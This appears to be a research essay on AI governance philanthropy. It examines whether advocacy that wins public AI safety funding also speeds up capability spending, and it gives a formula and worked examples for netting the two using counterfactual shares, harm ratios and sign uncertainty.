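The fourth premise needs a reason to think that reaching powerful AI sooner is worse. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race therefore leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety or for the public to debate the risks.

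In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, cites company reports of outside safety testing that lasted a few days or weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that some of the change came from more practised testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said in a policy that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

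This evidence is about rivalry, though, and public spending can speed up AI without increasing rivalry. Buying computers for universities may bring every company's progress forward by a day without giving any of them a new reason to skip a safety test, whereas a president who declares a race to AGI may give them one before the government spends anything. When the budget is small, the way politicians justify it could easily do more harm than the spending itself.

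Landau-Taylor denies that delay helps. People who want to delay AI, he says, assume that society will handle it better later, but American institutions have been getting less competent. He would have trusted Eisenhower's administration with a world-changing technology more than Obama's, and Obama's more than Biden's. A delay could push AGI into a worse period as easily as into a better one. To decide well whether to delay, someone would have to know when AGI is coming and how institutions will change. He thinks nobody knows either, and he would rather repair the institutions.

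His argument is stronger against a delay of decades than against one of months. Governments don't decline much in six months, but researchers can test a model or fix a flaw in that time. He says supporters of delay can't explain how a slower pace would produce more care, but longer testing is one obvious possibility. He would be right to reply that companies might not use the time that way. A chip shortage, for example, would slow everyone down without reducing the pressure to release models early.

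### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. All of them will die without a major medical advance, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. On his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average but could live for about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. By that reasoning, they should accept even a 97 per cent risk of death, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

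That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting can be better than either if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

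A simplified version of his trade-off starts from the roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's people who die each year. Suppose superintelligence would save them if it went well, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it would kill everyone instead. A year's delay would then, in expectation, deprive 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 per cent, of people now alive of a very long life. For people now alive, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Many safety researchers would expect a year of work to achieve more than that and many sceptics would expect less, but nobody has measured the effect.

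The answer changes for anyone who also counts future generations. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Even a few days can matter on this kind of reasoning. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, then losing 4.3 days raises it by about one in 8,500. With 8 billion people alive, that is over 900,000 expected deaths. About 700,000 people die of all causes in the same 4.3 days, and a superintelligence that arrived sooner might have saved some of them. Much of the harm ratio comes from converting days into expected deaths, a step that an evaluator skips by dismissing four days as negligible.

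### How rival states might react

If one country's public spending on AI leads other countries to spend more, it speeds up AI by more than its own size suggests. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one, and that the race could end in war. Each side would struggle to judge the other's progress, because AI progress is much harder to measure than missiles are to count. But they also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over its data centres unless the threat seemed very concrete.

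The evidence that China has reacted to American restrictions is stronger than the evidence that it has reacted to American spending. Chan testified that export controls on chips had pushed China into a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. He also testified, in line with Lu's account, that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If so, they have little reason to respond to a supercomputer for American universities, but they might respond to an American project that openly set out to win a race to AGI.

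Foreign companies can react as well. Moretti and his co-authors found that when one government paid for more research in an industry, foreign companies in that industry also spent more on research.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the same volume as Brundage, that faster development could stabilize relations between states. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when no government can tell how far its rivals have got. States that can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst, as America and the Soviet Union did in their crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

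Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see things like test results and the scale of training runs, and she admits that a state might gain an advantage by hiding them. A race gives everyone more reason to hide them, and the Pentagon's planned data centres are for classified work. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up could remove decades of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, there is much less uncertainty to remove, and less time for governments to agree on what to reveal. Her case therefore supports open research programmes better than it supports a secret national project, which is the kind of spending most likely to change the pace.

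### One project or several

Some people accept that a national project would be fast but still want one, because they think it would be safer than competing companies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this view in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it could also make China race harder, so its effect on racing is unclear. Its effect on security is also unclear, because the government could help guard a single project, but spies would have more reason to attack it. Forethought was more confident that centralising would concentrate power, since whoever ran the project would have no domestic competitor to check them. It leaned against a single project largely for that reason.

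The year gained from pooling makes the choice harder. Aschenbrenner hoped that America would use part of its lead over China to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it will, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. But a single project could carry out Bostrom's plan more easily than several companies, since a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't.

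Suppose a national project reaches AGI a year early and then pauses for six months before deploying it. The world still gets AGI six months sooner than it would have from the companies. Researchers lose a year of work on weaker systems and gain six months with AGI itself. On timing alone, the project is safer only if the government actually pauses and researchers learn more in those six months than they would have in the lost year.

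## How to net capability spending against safety gains

A campaign may help win both a testing institute and a supercomputer. To compare them, an evaluator needs a common unit, such as the good done by $1 million of safety spending. A $10 million testing programme then counts as 10 units, and a capability budget counts as −4 if its harm would cancel out the good done by $4 million of safety spending.

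### One estimate for both budgets

In that unit, the effect of a campaign is:

Net effect = G + s·S − c·C·d

S and C are the safety and capability budgets in millions of dollars, s and c are their counterfactual shares, and d is the harm ratio. G is the value of gains other than budgets, such as a law that makes companies test their models. G should also exclude anything that would have happened without the campaign.

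Suppose a legislature votes $50 million for AI safety and $2 billion for AI computing after a campaign about the dangers of AI, the same proportions as in Canada's 2024 package. Suppose also that the campaign wins no new rules and accounts for half of the safety money and a twentieth of the computing money, shares invented for this example. It has then added 0.5 × 50 = $25 million to safety spending and 0.05 × 2,000 = $100 million to capability spending. It breaks even if a capability dollar does a quarter as much harm as a safety dollar does good (d = 0.25).

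| Share of the capability budget (c) | Capability money moved | Break-even harm ratio | Net effect if d = 0.1 | Net effect if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $20 million | 1.25 | +23 | +5 |
| 0.05 | $100 million | 0.25 | +15 | −75 |
| 0.2 | $400 million | 0.0625 | −15 | −375 |

Because the capability budget is forty times the size of the safety budget, an error of one percentage point in c changes the net estimate by $20 million, while the same error in s changes it by $500,000. Advocates mostly have reason to study s, though, since donors want to know how much safety money the advocates won.

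If the campaign cost $1 million, its organisers could instead tell donors that they helped to secure $2,050 million for AI, or $2,050 for every dollar spent. That figure includes money that would have been spent anyway and combines budgets that may have opposite effects. It also rises with the capability budget, so another $1 billion for supercomputers would raise it by about half, even though that money would do 12.5 units of harm with c = 0.05 and d = 0.25.

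G is easy to inflate because it doesn't appear in any budget. With c = 0.2 and d = 0.25, the package does 100 units of harm and 25 of good, so a campaigner can bring the net harm to zero by claiming that a new testing rule is worth 75 units. Luke Muehlhauser, who has led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a reason to be sceptical of such claims from public campaigns. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits most of the concrete progress on extreme AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include the network of AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, and controls on chip exports. He adds that earlier writing about AI risk influenced many of these people, so a public warning may deserve some credit years later. Open Philanthropy funded some of this behind-the-scenes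 work, which gives him a reason to rate it highly.

### Finding the harm ratio

An evaluator can roughly estimate the harm ratio from how much the spending speeds up AI. If a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, then $5 billion of public computing, which speeds up AI by 4.3 days, raises the risk by about 0.0000024 points per $1 million. Suppose $1 billion of safety research lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, or 0.0001 points per $1 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a harm ratio of about 0.024, and at that ratio the example package does good on balance even if c is 0.2.

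If $1 billion of safety research lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the harm ratio is about 0.24, and the package barely breaks even with c = 0.05. Nobody has measured either figure. The calculation covers only ordinary computing budgets. A programme that persuades another country to race, or companies to skip tests, could have a ratio well above 1.

Experienced people don't even agree that the net effect is positive. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes hundreds of hours of discussion between Muehlhauser and other veterans of the field, who had very little consensus on which policy goals do more good than harm, or on whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. By April 2023 he was more willing to choose, and in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* he listed a dozen goals that he thought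 would probably improve the outcome.

Holden Karnofsky had earlier worried about the opposite error. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for making AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, he wrote that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". He feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to premature regulation, which might slow useful AI or drive research underground or abroad. On that view, new rules could make G negative, and faster AI progress could be a benefit. But Karnofsky was writing about the AI systems of 2016, which he thought posed few risks.

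Berger and Oehlsen wrote for the same foundation, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), that democracies should keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. A donor who agrees might give American computing a negative harm ratio and the same computers in China a positive one. That donor would be willing to add the two budgets together, but should still leave out money that would have been spent anyway and subtract any extra spending by China in response.

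### A good average and a very bad worst case

An evaluator who is unsure of the harm ratio can give several values a probability. With c = 0.05, the example package might look like this:

| Harm ratio | Probability | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +25 |
| 0.1 | 15% | +15 |
| 2 | 5% | −175 |

The expected net effect is 0.8 × 25 + 0.15 × 15 − 0.05 × 175 = +13.5. It is positive because the campaign does good in 95 per cent of cases, but the sign risk (the chance of net harm) is 5 per cent, and the possible loss is seven times the largest possible gain. The average is also fragile, and would fall to zero if the chance of the worst case rose from 5 per cent to just under 12 per cent and the chance of no harm fell from 80 per cent by the same amount.

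Muehlhauser gives a similar example in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that it does 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, and the cost of each unit doubles from $25,000 to $50,000. Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" and said it was often reason enough for the foundation not to pursue a goal. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other work, such as technical research grants.

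High leverage increases both the expected gain and the worst-case harm. If the example campaign costs $1 million, it produces an expected 13.5 units, compared with 1 unit from spending the money directly on safety research, which is why advocacy attracts donors. But the campaign also has a 5 per cent chance of doing 175 units of harm, which a research grant of that size could hardly do. If both budgets were ten times as large and the shares stayed the same, the chance of harm would still be 5 per cent, but the expected gain would be 135 units and the worst case −1,750.

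Donors can't remove this risk by supporting many campaigns, because if capability spending turns out to be very harmful, that will be true of the spending every campaign causes. Twenty campaigns like the one in the example would have a 5 per cent chance of doing 3,500 units of harm together. If their harm ratios were independent, about one in twenty would go badly, and the gains from the others would usually outweigh the harm.

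Climate donors have a similar problem, because many of their grants depend on the same assumptions. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, analyses correlated uncertainties together and discusses diversifying with investments whose results tend to move in opposite directions. A donor to AI advocacy could diversify in this way by also funding safety research that would be most useful if AI arrives early.

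These averages depend on the 5 per cent chance of the worst case, and it is hard to justify 5 rather than 1 or 20. With the probability of d = 0.1 fixed at 15 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of the worst case gives an expected net effect of +21.5, and a 20 per cent chance gives −16.5. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's work on cluelessness helps to explain what is wrong with picking a number in the middle. Some unknown consequences are equally likely whatever a person chooses, so the person can ignore them. In harder cases, there are serious arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. The harm ratio is one of the harder cases, because faster AI could leave less time for safety research but could also keep a careful country ahead of a careless one.

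*Causes and uncertainty*, an overview by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, similarly concludes that it is difficult to be confident in any one estimate for work on existential risk without much confidence in a particular scenario. For the example package, an honest evaluator might report a range from −16.5 to +21.5 and admit that the sign is unknown. The evaluator can then look for a version of the campaign that does good in all the scenarios behind that range.

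### Budgets that are hard to classify

Some capability money pays for computers that safety researchers use, and this can make the harm ratio negative. Suppose safety researchers get 20 per cent of the time on a public supercomputer, and each dollar's worth does 0.6 times as much good as a dollar of ordinary safety spending. If the other users have a harm ratio of 0.1, the ratio for the whole machine is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04. The $100 million of capability money in the example would then add 4 units of good. If safety researchers got only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be +0.03, and the money would do 3 units of harm. If the evaluator has already counted the researchers' computing time as part of the safety budget, including it here would count it twice.

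When a budget pays for many kinds of AI, a single average harm ratio can hide which spending causes most of the harm. Suppose $90 million of the $100 million goes to scientific tools with a harm ratio of 0.02, and $10 million goes to frontier models with a ratio of 2. The tools cause 1.8 units of harm and the frontier models cause 20, so a tenth of the money causes nearly all of the harm and offsets most of the campaign's gain of 25 units.

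The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. An AI system that finds flaws in software is a capability, but it may have a negative harm ratio if defenders get it months before attackers do. If attackers get it first, or if the flaws are in machines that nobody can update, the same system may do harm. An evaluator who follows this principle needs a separate harm ratio for each main part of a budget that takes into account who will have the technology first.

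Some advocates oppose the spending that their warnings helped to cause, as Dan Hendrycks may have done when he argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Their intentions don't change the effect of the money, but their opposition can reduce c. Suppose an advocate's warnings raise the chance of a $2 billion programme by 8 percentage points and the advocate's opposition lowers it by 3. The net share is 0.05, and the expected capability spending is $100 million. If the opposition instead lowers the chance by 10 points, the net share is −0.02, and the advocate deserves credit for preventing an expected $40 million of spending.

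A donor deciding what to fund next should assess warning officials and opposing the programme separately. Once officials have heard the warnings, a grant to oppose the programme can't cause the 8 points that the warnings added, so the donor should count only the 3 points that the opposition removes. A historian assessing the whole movement would count both.

Governments also announce budgets they never fund, as Britain did with much of its computing money. Before the legislature votes, the evaluator should multiply each budget by the chance it will survive. If the safety money in the example has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and the computing money has a 30 per cent chance, the campaign moves an expected $22.5 million for safety and $30 million for capabilities, so it breaks even at d = 0.75. In some countries the computing money will be more likely to survive, because a supercomputer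 has a site, a supplier and a local politician who will defend it, while a testing programme may have none of these.

After the event, the evaluator should replace these estimates with what the government actually spent. But an unfunded proposal can still do harm. If a president declares a race to AGI and the legislature refuses to pay for it, a rival may respond to the declaration anyway. Capability spending doesn't include that harm, so the evaluator has to enter it in G as a negative number.

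### How evaluators treat possible harm

The most explicit treatment is Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws 150,000 combinations of values from those ranges. For each combination, a project can succeed, achieve nothing or backfire. A project to prevent extinction can cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and the default settings give AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk.

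The Rethink Priorities defaults for a very large project to prevent disasters from misaligned AI included a 97.3 per cent chance of no effect. If the project had an effect, there was a 30 per cent chance that it was harmful, and the harm was 30 per cent as large as the benefit would have been. The possibility of harm therefore removed about 13 per cent of the expected benefit (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). In the example package, it removes 46 per cent, reducing the expected gain from 25 to 13.5. The difference arises mostly because a campaign can raise capability spending far more than safety spending, so its harm can be much larger than its benefit. Someone who used these defaults for a lobbying campaign could easily overestimate its expected benefit.

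When the designers allowed for a long future, the average result also switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilized only with billions of runs. Rare outcomes dominate the average because huge populations might exist if humanity survives.

A more important limitation for netting budgets is that the model draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warns that correlations left out of the model could reverse its results. The counterfactual share and the harm ratio are probably correlated, since both are likely to be low for university computers and higher for a national AGI project.

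Suppose that c has a 75 per cent chance of being 0 and a 25 per cent chance of being 0.2, so it still averages 0.05. If c is independent of d, the expected net effect of the example package is still +13.5. If c is 0.2 in every case where d = 2, the expected net effect falls to about −16, although neither average has changed.

An average of the possible outcomes also understates how much some donors want to avoid harm. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three kinds of aversion: to terrible states of the world, to doing no good or causing harm oneself, and to acting on unknown probabilities. A donor who mainly wants to avoid terrible states of the world may still support risky work against extinction, because extinction could also happen if the donor did nothing. For a donor with even a slight aversion to wasting money or causing harm,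 the riskier existential-risk projects in the study were worse than doing nothing. Projects with smaller benefits and less chance of backfiring did better.

To apply a simpler version of this aversion to the example package, suppose a donor counts each unit of harm as k times as bad as a unit of benefit is good. The expected value is then 22.25 − 8.75k, which falls to zero when k is about 2.5. A donor who thinks causing harm is three times as bad as failing to do an equal amount of good would therefore turn the campaign down, even though it does good on average.

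Founders Pledge points out that when a grant persuades other people to donate, $20 raised for a charity may displace other funding, and the donors would have used it for something else. An evaluator should apply the same test to government spending. If the $25 million of extra safety money came out of other research that did 0.4 times as much good, the real gain is 15 units rather than 25. If capability money replaces a more dangerous weapons programme, the harm ratio should be lower.

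This reasoning is very useful for s and c, but it doesn't provide a value for d, the harm ratio. Evaluators of giving campaigns can often ignore that ratio, because a charity that raises money for malaria nets rarely raises forty times as much for something that might spread malaria. Anyone who applies the method to AI policy has to add it.

Coefficient Giving asks grant applicants about harm but gives no formula for weighing it against benefit, leaving that to judgment. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, told applicants to identify significant downside risks and show that they could judge which ones mattered most. The foundation did not require projects to be free of risk, and it planned to look at risks mainly in full applications, after a short first stage. Its test of cost-effectiveness included costs that a project imposes on others, but its example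 was the time of evaluators and collaborators. A public budget for training larger models could be a far greater cost.

The omission is understandable in a call that ranged from legal research to fellowships. But the foundation knows how to subtract harm, as Muehlhauser's example showed in 2020, and it now supports much work that could influence budgets. *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving's short description of its main AI fund, reports more than 570 grants and lists the fund's aims but doesn't discuss how a grant might backfire. Asking applicants for policy grants to estimate c as well as s would add little to the form.

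GiveWell publishes detailed cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities, but AI safety donors have no equivalent. According to a comment in the online discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, including on policy work in the United States and Europe.

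Some advisers encourage donors to support more advocacy. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. That is a good reason to expect an extra dollar to have unusual influence. But if few people are talking to legislators about AI, an extra adviser may also have unusual influence over the computing budget.

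### Choices that change the estimate

Advocates can affect every term in the formula except perhaps the size of the capability budget, and they have most control over their message. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls for the American government to wake up to AGI and to prepare for coordination with China. An official who accepts both has a reason to negotiate, but one who accepts only the first may end up agreeing with Michael Kuiken, who wanted America to build AGI first. Advocates can lower this risk by making coordination the main request of a briefing, so that officials can't easily repeat the claim about AGI's power without it.

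Strategic framing can increase capability spending even when the bill is about safety. Berger and Oehlsen list the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act among valuable proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices. A title about dominance may win votes for those rules and so increase G. It may also support the argument for a computing budget in a different committee, which would increase c. Ethical stories interested state legislators as much as stories about competition did, so advocates could test other titles before choosing one about dominance.

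What advocates ask for also matters. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. It argues that some policies, such as giving regulators better information and legal powers, reduce risk with little effect on innovation. These policies mostly need staff and laws rather than supercomputers, so a campaign for them could increase G without giving anyone a new reason to fund capabilities.

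The risk of sending a harmful message also rises when several groups can each act alone. Suppose five groups consider telling officials that China is about to build AGI, and the true net effect of doing so is −10. Each group estimates the effect independently, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 20. A single group has a 31 per cent chance of concluding that the warning would do good. The chance that at least one of the five concludes this is about 84 per cent, and one is enough, because officials can't forget what they have heard. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

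A group that wants to issue such a warning should therefore find out whether others have considered and rejected it, and if so, lower its own estimate of the warning's benefit. This correction matters much less for endorsing a bill, because one mistaken group can rarely pass a bill alone. But if every group waits for the others to agree, the most pessimistic one can block a warning that would have done good.

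Putting safety and computing money in separate bills may reduce the worst case at very little cost. Suppose the safety money is harder to pass alone, so s falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but safety advocates no longer help pass the computing money, so c falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The campaign then moves $15 million for safety and $20 million for capabilities.

| | One bill | Separate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even harm ratio | 0.25 | 0.75 |
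| Expected net effect, with a 5% chance that d = 2 | +13.5 | +12.7 |
| Expected net effect, with a 20% chance that d = 2 | −16.5 | +6.7 |
| Worst case | −175 | −25 |

The separate bills do slightly less good on the original probabilities, but they do good on average across the whole range from 1 to 20 per cent, so an evaluator who can't choose a probability within that range can still recommend them. This result depends on c falling a long way. If the computing money would pass just as easily without safety advocates, c was already close to zero, and splitting the bills only makes the safety money harder to win. Legislators also often combine budgets whatever advocates want, but advocates can then still endorse the safety provisions without endorsing the rest.

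An earmark reserves part of a capability budget for safety. Setting aside 5 per cent of a $2 billion computing budget would give safety researchers $100 million worth of computing time, twice the safety budget in the example. If they would have received $60 million worth anyway, the earmark adds $40 million. The gain is smaller still if the earmark frees researchers' own machines for capability work, as could happen with the NAIRR. The calculation should also include any effect on the bill's chances of passing. A legislator uneasy about paying for more powerful AI may vote for the bill because part of the money is for safety. If the earmark raised the bill's chances by 5 percentage points, it would add another $100 million to expected capability spending.

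Conditions on the use of public computing can do more than an earmark because they can lower the harm ratio, d, for the entire budget. A government could require anyone who trains a large model on public machines to protect it from theft and test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If such conditions lowered d from 0.1 to 0.08 across the $2 billion, they would prevent 40 units of harm, compared with the campaign's gain of 25 units from safety money. Most of this benefit comes from the 95 per cent of the budget that the campaign did not cause, and the evaluator should count that part in G. Only the other 5 per cent affects the last term of the formula.

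Conditions on public money work only on people who need it. A company with its own data centres can turn down a free supercomputer and train its model without the required tests. Most users of academic machines are too far from the frontier to do much harm. Advocates would probably gain more by attaching conditions to guaranteed purchases, power connections and other help that the leading companies want and can't easily get elsewhere.
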